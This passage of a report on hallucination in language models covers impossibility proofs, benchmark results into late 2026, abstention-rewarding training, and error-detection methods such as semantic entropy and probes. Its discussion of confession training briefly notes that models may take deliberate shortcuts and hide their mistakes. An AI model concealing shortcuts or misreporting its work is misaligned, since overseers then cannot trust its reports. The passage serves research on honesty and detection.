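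Shi and colleagues show why this affects language models. Suppose a model could answer the halting question correctly for all but a finite number of programs. Someone could then store the right answers for the exceptions in a table and use the model for the rest. Together, the table and the model would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed is impossible. Any model must therefore fail on infinitely many programs.

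*LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* argues that every stage of a model's construction and use, from compiling the training data to generating text, has a non-zero probability of producing hallucinations, and that neither better data nor fact-checking can eliminate them. But the argument relies on undecidability, which only means that no single method works in every case. A fact-checker can still confirm that a court case exists. A non-zero probability can also be extremely small, and the paper's conclusion would hold even for a chatbot that hallucinated once in a trillion answers.

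Shi and colleagues describe another limit, closer to everyday experience. A model has a finite capacity, so it cannot reproduce unlimited amounts of text that follows no pattern. In their example, a model is asked to recite the third paragraph on page 78 of *1984* word for word. If it has not stored the paragraph, it may paraphrase it or make one up. This limit is real and helps to explain why models get details wrong, but again the model could say that it doesn't have the text.

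### Four properties that cannot all hold

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, takes a different approach. The argument concerns how a model combines pieces of knowledge, and it applies to any question that requires such combining. Karpowicz would like a reply to have four properties:

- It is truthful.
- It conserves information, so it contains nothing that the model's knowledge does not support.
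- It reveals the relevant knowledge that the model has.
- It is the best reply which that knowledge allows.

The theorem is that no model can achieve all four at once on such questions.

Karpowicz describes the inside of a model as an auction in which components with partial knowledge bid to influence the reply. The first proof applies the Green–Laffont theorem from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set rules for people with private information. In the theorem's original setting, no system of payments can always make honesty each person's best policy, choose the best outcome for the group and balance its budget at the same time. The second proof covers components that produce probabilities, using the theory of scoring rules, which reward accurate forecasts. The third analyses the formula a transformer uses to combine its components' contributions. In the second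 and third proofs, the combined result is more confident than the separate contributions justify.

An example in the paper shows how much depends on the choice of properties. A user asks how talks between two countries ended. The model knows that the talks took place and that one side wanted a trade agreement, but it doesn't know the outcome. If it invents a trade deal, it is untruthful. If it only says that it has no information about the outcome, it withholds what it knows. It could also reply that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement but that it doesn't know the outcome. Karpowicz accepts that this reply is truthful and uses the available knowledge, but objects that it "may appear irritating and unsatisfying" next to a decisive made-up answer.

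Most users would probably regard that reply as the right one. The theorem requires a model to give up one of the four properties, but that property need not be truthfulness. Karpowicz similarly suggests that a medical system might put truthfulness first and a creative writing tool might not. The paper's remark that hallucinations "will manifest one way or the other" depends on using the word very broadly. The paper's list of unreasonable replies includes ignoring available knowledge and making a lucky guess, neither of which is a confident falsehood.

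### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suzuki and colleagues accept that every model fails on infinitely many inputs, but they deny that this explains the errors people see in practice. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is right on the first 20 questions and wrong on all the others fails on infinitely many questions, but users would see an error only about once in a million questions.

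To make this general, they define the hallucination probability of a model h:

- HP(h) = Pr(h(S) ∉ F₀(S))

Here S is a question drawn at random from those that users ask, and F₀(S) is the set of acceptable replies to it. Suzuki and colleagues prove that some training method can push this probability below any target above zero. The result holds for any F₀, computable or not, and for any mix of questions. It requires enough training examples, all with acceptable answers, and their questions must come from the same mix that users will ask.

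The method in their proof is a program called the Rote Memorizer. It stores every question and answer in the training data, repeats the stored answer when a question comes up again, and otherwise returns an empty string. With enough data, the program will have stored nearly all the questions people commonly ask. There may be infinitely many other questions, but people rarely ask any of them.

Nobody could build a useful chatbot this way, because the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the questions. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that this growth is unavoidable for any method that assumes nothing about language. Below a certain amount of data, any such method has an expected error rate of at least one half for some possible set of correct answers and some mix of questions. Real models need far less data because language and the world have patterns, which Suzuki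 and colleagues deliberately leave out of the proof. The positive theorem therefore does not show that developers will make hallucination negligible.

It does refute a common inference from the diagonal argument. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* proves that models fail on infinitely many inputs and describes hallucination as "pervasive rather than exceptional". That doesn't follow, because users may almost never enter any of those inputs. If a chatbot is often wrong, the cause must be in its data or algorithms, as Suzuki and colleagues argue. The diagonal argument gives no reason to think that these can't be improved.

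Whether a very small probability of error is good enough is a separate question. Suzuki and colleagues draw a comparison with data compression, where engineers accept a negligible risk of losing information, but they admit that the answer may depend on the field. An average over all questions can hide errors on unusual ones, and a question about a rare disease may matter more than many questions about film stars.

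### What abstention costs

OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. The fixed-list program described earlier never states a falsehood if its list is correct, but under Xu and colleagues' definition it hallucinates every time it declines a question that has an answer. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to define hallucination. Abstaining also works for the trick question above, since a chatbot that refuses to answer yes or no says nothing false.

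But a system that always abstains is useless, so Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, asks how many questions a system that never errs can be guaranteed to answer. The system can reply "yes", "no" or "abstain", and only a wrong "yes" or "no" counts as a hallucination.

The main example comes from formal arithmetic, whose axioms prove some statements and refute others. A program can list either group by working through all possible proofs. But logicians have known since the 1950s that the two groups are computably inseparable, meaning that no program that always finishes can sort one from the other.

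Suppose that a chatbot always replies, is never wrong, and gives a definite answer to every statement in both groups. It would answer yes to everything provable and to nothing refutable, so it would be the sorting program that cannot exist. A chatbot that always replies and is never wrong must therefore abstain on some statements that the axioms settle. There must be infinitely many of these, because a programmer could store the answers to a finite number of them in a table.

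Some statements have neither a proof nor a refutation, so a search for either would never end. A system that has to reply must stop searching at some point, and it will miss some proofs that a longer search would have found. Imamura considers a program that keeps searching, but a user waiting for its reply could never tell whether one was coming.

Not every part of mathematics has this problem. Imamura gives the example of Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. An algorithm can in principle settle every statement in it. Xu and colleagues include the same theory in their list of problems on which today's models must hallucinate, because settling a statement takes time that grows doubly exponentially with its length. Both are right about the mathematics. A fast program cannot settle all these statements, but it can avoid false answers by abstaining on the ones that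 would take too long.

Imamura describes the theorem as a worst-case result that does not estimate how often deployed systems hallucinate. The theorem also does not rule out correct answers about any finite collection of facts, because a program can look them up in a table. For example, nothing in the theory of computation prevents a chatbot from giving the birthday of every living person correctly. The obstacle is getting the records into the system and keeping them up to date.

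Bowen Xu has a more practical objection to relying on abstention. Someone who tells a system that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x will expect it to work out 1 × 2, even if that calculation was not in its training data. A useful system has to go beyond the data it was given, and no amount of past experience guarantees that the future will be similar. Bowen Xu therefore distinguishes errors of memory, which developers can in principle correct, from errors of generalisation, which they cannot rule out. Adding a second model to detect errors does not solve the problem, because the detector has to generalise too.

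This is a good argument that a useful system will sometimes be wrong, as people are. It is less conclusive that the system must state falsehoods confidently, because a system can generalise and still say that it is unsure. But deciding when to sound unsure also requires judging new cases, so the system can get that wrong too. How much a chatbot must abstain to avoid most errors therefore depends in practice on how well it can judge its own answers.

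### Outside sources

Xu and colleagues say that their theorem about individual models does not apply to a system that gets information about the truth from outside its training examples, such as from a database or a search engine. Shi and colleagues develop this idea into an "oracle escape". In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers certain questions, even ones that no program can answer. Shi and colleagues' theorem states that there is a truth on which every ordinary model hallucinates but a model with an oracle never does.

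The proof is very short because Shi and colleagues define the truth as whatever the oracle answers, and the model repeats that answer. A source that is right by definition removes all errors, but we can infer little from this about retrieval, in which a model reads documents that may be wrong, out of date or irrelevant.

In their own experiment, they gave Mistral-7B, a small openly available model, a set of invented scientific facts that it could not already have known. With retrieval, it answered about 98.6% of questions correctly, so even a clean source did not remove every error. When they corrupted 15% of the data, they report 76.5% for retrieval alone. A system that also trained the model on frequently used facts did better, at 92.3%.

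The diagonal argument also applies if the outside source is fixed in advance, because a model and an unchanging database together form one larger program, which gets at least one truth wrong. An outside source avoids this problem only to the extent that it keeps up with the facts, as a well-kept court register does, and that depends on the people who maintain it rather than on the theory of computation.

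### Three senses of "inherent"

People who call hallucination inherent may mean that any system will make some error on some input, that a system which must always answer will have an error rate above zero, or that chatbots will keep making frequent errors in ordinary use. These claims differ greatly in strength, and the proofs support them to different degrees.

| Work | Some error on some input, for any system | Error above zero if the system must always answer | High error rate in ordinary use |
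|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Yes, if abstaining counts as an error | Yes, if users ask the critical questions | No |
| *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* | Yes, if abstaining counts as an error | Yes, if users ask undecidable questions | No |
| *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* | Yes, if abstaining counts as an error | Yes, if users ask the critical questions | Suggested, but not proved |
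| Shi and colleagues | Yes, without an oracle and if abstaining counts as an error | Yes, without an oracle and if users ask the critical questions | No |
| Karpowicz | No, because a model can give up a property other than truthfulness | Not directly | No |
| Imamura | No, because a system can abstain | Yes, if users ask undecidable questions | No |

If a hallucination is a confident falsehood, hallucination is not inevitable, because a system can abstain. Still, no system can answer every possible question correctly.

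The claim about systems that must always answer is correct, and proving it hardly requires the theory of computation. OpenAI agrees that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real-world questions are unanswerable, for example when the information is unavailable. A chatbot that has to give a definite answer to such questions will sometimes be wrong. But the error rate from this could be large or tiny, depending on how often people ask such questions.

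None of these proofs shows that errors must be frequent in ordinary use. The singleton bound of Kalai and colleagues predicts an error rate, but only for pretrained models. Only testing can show how often the chatbots that people use hallucinate.

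## How far has training reduced hallucination?

On AA-Omniscience, where models answer expert-level questions from memory, the best net score rose from just above zero in November 2025 to 67 in December 2026. The leading models now answer far more questions correctly, and some are also much more likely to abstain when they can't. But these two improvements have not gone together. The model with the most correct answers still gives a wrong answer, instead of abstaining, on more than half of the remaining questions.

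### The record since November 2025

When Jackson and colleagues launched the test, all but three of the models they had tried were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. The top scorer, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a hallucination rate of 48% and a net score only slightly above zero. These figures imply that it got about a third of the questions right and nearly as many wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had higher accuracy but guessed much more. Their hallucination rates were over three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had the lowest rate, given in the launch article as both 26% and 28%.

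Larger models were generally more accurate at the launch, but they did not always have higher net scores. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a higher net score than larger versions of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, because Llama's hallucination rate was only 51%.

By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the Artificial Analysis board with a net score of 33, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview was second with 16. The older model's accuracy was 56% and the newer one's was 55%, so they knew about the same amount. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy shows that wrong answers fell from 40% of all questions to 22%. (The same board gave Claude 4.1 Opus a hallucination rate of 0%. That is hard to square with 48% at the launch, and one of the two figures is probably a fault in the data.)

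OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model in April 2026, but its hallucination rate was 86%, so it usually guessed when it didn't know. In September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Later that month, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 15% and an accuracy of 50% for Google's new model.

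The table gives results for some of the leading models. Figures marked "about" follow by arithmetic from the published ones.

| Test version | Date | Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nov 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | about 33% | about 32% | 48% |
| 1 | Mar 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56% | about 40% | about 91% |
| 1 | Mar 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | about 22% | about 49% |
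| 1 | Sept 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 59% | about 38% | 92% |
| 1 | Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 63% | about 19% | 51% |
| 1 | Sept 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | about 8% | 15% |
| 1.1 | Oct 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | about 5% | 11% |
| 1.1 | Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 65–77% | about 14–21% | 59% |
| 1.1 | Dec 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |

Because of the October revision, rows from different versions of the test are not strictly comparable. Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions and those it had published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or had errors. Net scores fell by 2 points on average, and the median change was only 0.6. The small drop is some evidence that models' earlier scores did not come mainly from memorising the published questions, though the other changes make it hard to be sure.

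Argon's hallucination rate changed much more than the average, falling from 15% to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's barely moved, from 51% to 50%. Argon's wrong answers fell from about 8% of all questions to about 2%. Faulty questions may be part of the reason, since they raise the rate most for a model that rarely guesses. Both of Argon's rates describe the same model, so the drop to 4% is not a further improvement in Argon.

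### Knowledge without restraint, and restraint without knowledge

Anthropic's leading models have not become more restrained by this measure. The hallucination rate was 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus and is about 57% for Claude Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, compared with about 32% for Opus. The drop came from greater knowledge, not an easier test, since revising the test lowered most scores.

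Google's models instead reduced wrong answers by answering fewer questions. Between Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 4 Argon, accuracy on the first version of the test fell by 6 points and wrong answers fell by 32 points. The later Gemini 4 Carbon was 10 points more accurate than Argon and somewhat more likely to guess when it didn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) still ranked its hallucination rate the second lowest of any model.

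OpenAI's record is less steady. The rate fell sharply to 50% with GPT-6 Astra, but Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Fable on accuracy, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, which answered about 65% of questions correctly. Its wrong answers could therefore be anywhere from about 14% to 21% of all questions. GPT-6 Astra was no more accurate than Opus, so it must have been wrong on at least 17%. The new model thus guesses more readily when it lacks an answer, but it may not give more wrong answers overall.

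How long a model reasons before it replies can also affect how often it hallucinates. On Artificial Analysis' December leaderboard, Carbon's hallucination rate is 4% at the medium setting and 11% at high. Extra reasoning may produce an answer plausible enough for the model to give. Fable shows no such effect. Between its high and maximum settings, its accuracy rises from 77% to 79% and its share of wrong answers stays at 12% or 13%. A one-point difference means little because each model answers each of the 3,000 questions only once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and chance alone can move a share near 12% by about one point either way.

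### What restraint costs

The leading models have done much better than abstaining at random, which would reduce hallucination but lose correct answers at the same rate as wrong ones. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the share of questions that got only a partial answer or none rose from about 3% to about 18%, yet accuracy went up. The new model must have abstained mainly on questions the old one would have got wrong.

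Argon got 5 fewer questions right per hundred than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the same version of the test, but it also got about 14 fewer wrong. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least 36% as much harm as a correct answer does good (5 divided by 14). Few people who rely on an answer without checking it would put the harm lower than that. But Argon withheld a full answer on about 42% of the questions, compared with 23% for Gemini, and users who wanted a lead to follow up would have noticed.

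### How training can reward abstention

Artificial Analysis tests finished models, so its results can't show which training change made GPT-6 Astra or Argon more restrained. Published research describes several methods that would have this effect, but researchers have mostly tried them on much smaller models.

The most direct method is to change the reward. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, and a grader scores each one. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Suppose one of eight answers is right, five are wrong and two are abstentions. The table shows how far each kind of answer scores above or below the average under two scoring rules.

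| Scoring rule | Average score | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 1, abstention 0, wrong 0 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| Right 1, abstention 0, wrong −1 | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Training under the first rule discourages abstentions exactly as much as wrong answers. Training under the second encourages abstentions, though less than correct answers. The rules differ even more when the model gives no correct answers. If six responses to a question are wrong and two are abstentions, all eight score zero under the first rule, and the model learns nothing from the question. The abstentions still score higher than the wrong answers under the second rule.

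Wei, Yang and colleagues used a three-way reward of this kind to train openly available Llama and Qwen models in *TruthRL* (2025). They compared it with the same kind of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. Across four tests of factual knowledge, the three-way reward reduced hallucinations by 28.9% and improved a combined truthfulness score by 21.1%. That is a real gain from a very simple change, but most of the hallucinations remained.

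The penalty can be too light or too heavy. With a penalty of 1, even a perfectly trained model would give many wrong answers to hard questions, because it would answer whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong. But if a model is usually wrong early in training, a heavier penalty makes always abstaining the quickest way to stop losing points, and the model may stop attempting questions it could have learned to answer. The penalty also can't teach a model to abstain on the right questions if nothing inside it separates what it knows from what it doesn't.

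Ordinary reinforcement learning can make hallucination worse. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), Song, Shi and Zhao trained models with standard rewards for solving problems, then gave them math problems that lacked the information needed for a solution. The training had cut the models' refusal rate by more than 80%. Every problem they were rewarded for had an answer, so they learned to treat every problem as answerable. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training material, the models regained much of their tendency to decline, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

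This remedy requires few resources, and it suggests that the damage comes from gaps in the training material rather than from reinforcement learning itself. However, it deals most directly with questions that are visibly incomplete. A question about an obscure person's birthday looks the same whether or not the model has stored the date. Earlier stages of training can also do harm. In Naboulsi's study of fabricated citations, most of the increase came before reinforcement learning, when the models were learning to imitate sample answers.

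Preference training suits longer answers, which are seldom wholly right or wrong. Developers show the model pairs of answers to the same request and train it to favour the better one. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues generated such pairs automatically. They used software to break each answer into claims and estimate how many were true, either by checking them against reference texts or by using the model's own confidence. They then trained the model to prefer the answer with the better score. The trained model's share of false claims was 58% lower in biographies and 40% lower in answers to medical questions than that of the standard chat version of Llama 2 at the same size.

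A model trained this way can improve its score by learning which claims it tends to get wrong. It can also improve its score by saying less, or by replacing "born in March 1931" with "born in the early twentieth century". Vaguer answers mislead less but are less useful, so the share of false claims should be read together with the number of true claims.

OpenAI researchers have tried a method that does not change the model's first answer. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues had a version of GPT-5 follow its answer with a separate report on whether it had complied with its instructions and where it had fallen short. They rewarded the report only for honesty and did not let it lower the answer's reward, which would have given the model an incentive to hide its mistakes. The reports often included faults that the main answers had left out, and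 training made the reports modestly more honest.

A confession does not prevent a hallucination, and it helps a user only if the product displays it or acts on it. Confessions also work better for faults the model detects, such as a deliberate shortcut, than for those it does not. If the model fails to detect that it invented a date, an honest confession will repeat the error.

### Getting easy questions right every time

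AA-Omniscience is hard by design, whereas *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy. Researchers at Google and Google DeepMind released the test on 24 November 2026. It has 544 prompts, some with pictures, arranged in families of four closely related prompts. In one prompt, the model must say how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Others test basic arithmetic, everyday reasoning and following simple instructions.

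The five best of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single attempt, and they solved every family of related prompts when one success was enough. When they had to be right across repeated attempts and all the prompts in a family, they averaged 85.8%. Small error rates add up under that rule, since a model that is right 97% of the time on each independent attempt will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. For the weakest model, the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time was 80 percentage points.

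*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 92.4% of question families right every time, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and then Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Rojas concludes that the best model still gets about one in thirteen easy questions wrong. This overstates the problem in two ways. The figure counts every family in which the model made at least one error, while the leading models' error rate on a single attempt is only 2% to 4%. Kelly and colleagues also kept an original question only if at least one of five older models had failed it in four tries, which excluded the easiest questions, those that all five got right every time.

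That selection may also have slightly favoured OpenAI in the ranking, because questions chosen because a particular model failed on them are likely to be somewhat harder for its successors. Of the five older models, two were from Google, two from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so many of the failures are not hallucinations in the usual sense. A model that miscounts mugs has misread a picture rather than made up a fact. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. Still, a user who gets a wrong count stated as fact has no more warning than one who gets an invented birthday. Nor can users assume that a chatbot that was right yesterday will be right about the same thing today.

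GPT-6.2 Astra is the most consistent model on easy questions, but when it fails to answer a hard factual question correctly, it gives a wrong answer 59% of the time. Evidently, training can make a model dependable on tasks within its ability without making it cautious about the rest.

### Long answers

Both tests ask for short answers that a grader can mark right or wrong. But many people ask chatbots for explanations, biographies or reports, each of which may contain dozens of claims. Researchers usually measure hallucination in these longer answers by the share of claims that are false, which can't be compared with either the hallucination rate or the wrong-answer share on AA-Omniscience.

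A chart from OpenAI gives hallucination rates for seven of its models, from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 generation, on three sets of requests for long factual answers, with web browsing turned off. The average rates range from 0.8% to 37.7%. The leading models have changed greatly since those seven, so the chart is a poor guide to rates in December 2026, but the spread is a reason not to quote one number for all long answers.

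Even a low error rate per claim can leave many answers with at least one error. If 1% of claims are false and the errors are independent, an answer with 50 claims has a 39% chance of containing a falsehood. At 5%, the chance is 92%. In practice errors tend to cluster, because a model with little information about a subject will get several claims wrong in the same answer. Fewer answers would therefore contain errors, but some of those would contain several.

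In a conversation, a model may also treat its own earlier mistake as fact and build on it. The HalluHard test was designed to measure this problem. AA-Omniscience resets after every question, so it does not capture this. It is also part of a suite that Artificial Analysis describes as primarily in English, so its scores may not apply to chatbots used in other languages.

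## Can a chatbot tell when it is likely to be wrong?

A chatbot can often tell when it is likely to be wrong, but not reliably. Its stated confidence, its internal activity and the consistency of its answers when it is asked the same question repeatedly all help to separate right answers from wrong ones. Each of these signals misjudges some answers, and consistency checks largely miss errors that the model repeats every time. A developer who wants few wrong answers therefore has to accept that the chatbot will also withhold some right ones.

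### What makes a forecast good

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, on about 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, and so on for every percentage. Kalai and colleagues credit this strict requirement to the statistician A. P. Dawid. The everyday sense of calibration described earlier applies the same requirement to a chatbot's confidence.

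A chatbot's confidence scores can be well calibrated without showing which answers are likely to be wrong. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A useful forecaster also gives higher numbers on wet days than on dry ones. Researchers measure this ability in chatbots with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

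Calibration also doesn't prevent hallucination. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, report 0% confidence each time and have no calibration error. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that a well-calibrated model can still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it says.

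### Before and after post-training

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether a model's confidence in the meaning of its answers matches how often they are right, a property called calibration. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence in Paris is 70%. In more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small models were as well calibrated as large ones.

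Pretraining tends to correct probabilities that are too high or too low. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that it also does this for the probabilities of an answer's meaning, however the answer is worded, but only if the model can estimate, before it writes the first word, how its answers will be distributed. That is easy for the capital of France and hard for a long calculation. As the theory predicts, pretrained models became miscalibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step. They were underconfident, because their most common answer was often right even when it was only modestly more common than the others.

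Training that rewards preferred answers has no such corrective effect, since it does not push the model to put only 60% of its probability on an answer that is right 60% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The pretrained version and one trained to imitate sample answers were fairly well calibrated, but the third, which was also trained on preferences, was much worse. Post-trained models were typically overconfident. This matches the loss of calibration in GPT-4 described earlier.

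A calibrated pretrained model still hallucinates. If 60% of its sampled answers give one date and the rest give various other dates, the samples together show its uncertainty, but a user sees only one of them.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest check is to ask the model how confident it is as a percentage, which works with any chatbot and adds only a few words to the reply. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and scored their stated confidence. The questions included mental arithmetic, the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book, and the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

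The study used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

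The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so a low score may simply mean that the model knows many of the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. If it had reported 82.7% confidence on every question, it would have scored 0.143. Its actual score was clearly better, so its stated confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

A chatbot's stated confidence can be far too high on harder problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, its average forecast was 62%, but it settled only nine, or 10%. Its forecasts were more useful for ranking the problems, with an AUC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance.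 It settled 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or above, and 5 of the other 70. This was a harder test than judging a finished answer, because the model had to predict the result of research.

The confidence that small models report is even less informative. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

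### Asking the same question several times

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer on another attempt. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this into a widely used test in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

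The method samples ten answers and uses a language model to group those that imply each other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. It then measures how spread out the groups are:

- semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of the probability that falls in each group, and the sum runs over all the groups. In the simplest version, p is the share of the sampled answers in that group. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. If they split 7, 2 and 1, it is about 0.8, and if all ten differ, it is about 2.3. A system can decline to answer when the entropy is above some limit.

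Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a similar measure that treated different wordings as different answers. It needs no training examples or access to the model's internals. But it multiplies the computing needed and can group answers incorrectly. In one case, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as conflicting answers and flagged a correct reply.

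### Errors the model repeats

Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception. Later work shows that this gap can be large.

Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, sampled three answers per question from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, a model answered "baseball" all three times (the correct answer is football). At least two of the three answers agreed in 16% to 77% of all hallucinations, depending on the model and the question set. A check based on agreement between answers detected these hallucinations about as well as chance, with AUCs from 0.34 to 0.55, but its AUCs were 0.80 to 0.96 when the wrong answers varied.

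Darshan and colleagues acknowledge that this contrast is partly true by definition, because they used agreement both to sort the errors and to detect them. When they measured variation in the full replies instead, the gap was smaller but still appeared in all 12 tests. A stricter definition of repetition gives lower figures. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of a small Llama model's hallucinations were identical in all ten samples.

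Agreement can therefore give false reassurance. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some question sets, nearly half of the answers a model repeated with the same meaning were wrong. Checking whether a different model's answers vary may help. In Darshan and colleagues' study, one model repeated a wrong answer on 248 questions that a second model also got wrong. The second model's answers varied on 181 of those questions and stayed the same on 67.

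Sources can also make a model consistently wrong. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) describes a filter that scored answers on whether they agreed with each other, stayed the same when the question was reworded, and overlapped with the supplied text. When two supplied sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o usually picked one and stuck to it, and the filter let through 7 of 10 such answers. Telling the model to abstain when the evidence was insufficient prevented all 10, but it also made the model decline 1 of 10 questions it could have answered. The test was small and used old models, but it shows why a developer might combine checks that fail in different ways.

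### Reading signals inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can train a small program, called a probe, to detect patterns that accompany errors. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it is asked the same question several times. A probe does not depend on this variation, so it can detect some errors that the model repeats. On a test of common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.77 to 0.92 for probes, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

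Probes do not always work this well. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested a small Llama model on questions about scientists. Models often got these questions wrong even though they could state the relevant facts separately. The best internal detector had an AUC of 0.66 and semantic entropy had 0.53, compared with 0.99 for a checker that could read the scientists' profiles. Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn in *Mycelium* that detector scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare because the benchmarks define and label hallucinations differently.

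Probes may be most practical for long answers, where a single score for the whole reply reveals little about which parts are wrong. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude check the names, dates and citations in thousands of long answers against the web. They then trained probes to flag the false ones as a model wrote them. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, their best probe had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy.

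Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation. But it caught only 72% of the false details when set to a level that wrongly flagged 10% of the true ones. In an answer with 100 such details, 10 of them false, it would flag about 7 false ones and 9 true ones, so more than half of its warnings would be mistaken. It is also not designed to catch false relations between real things, such as crediting a real discovery to the wrong real scientist. Its training labels contained errors too. In a controlled test, the labelling system found 81% of planted mistakes and wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged details.

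Developers without access to a model's internals can check a long answer by sampling other answers to the same prompt. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that split an answer into claims and test whether the other answers support each one. Comparing each claim with the other full answers worked at least as well as more complicated methods. Removing the least supported claims was highly effective at improving accuracy. This is a milder form of abstention, since the user loses the doubtful claims instead of the whole reply. It still misses false claims that appear in every sample.

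### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

All these methods produce a score, but a developer still has to decide how low the score must be before the chatbot declines to answer. Conformal abstention, which Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, sets this threshold with a statistical guarantee on the error rate.

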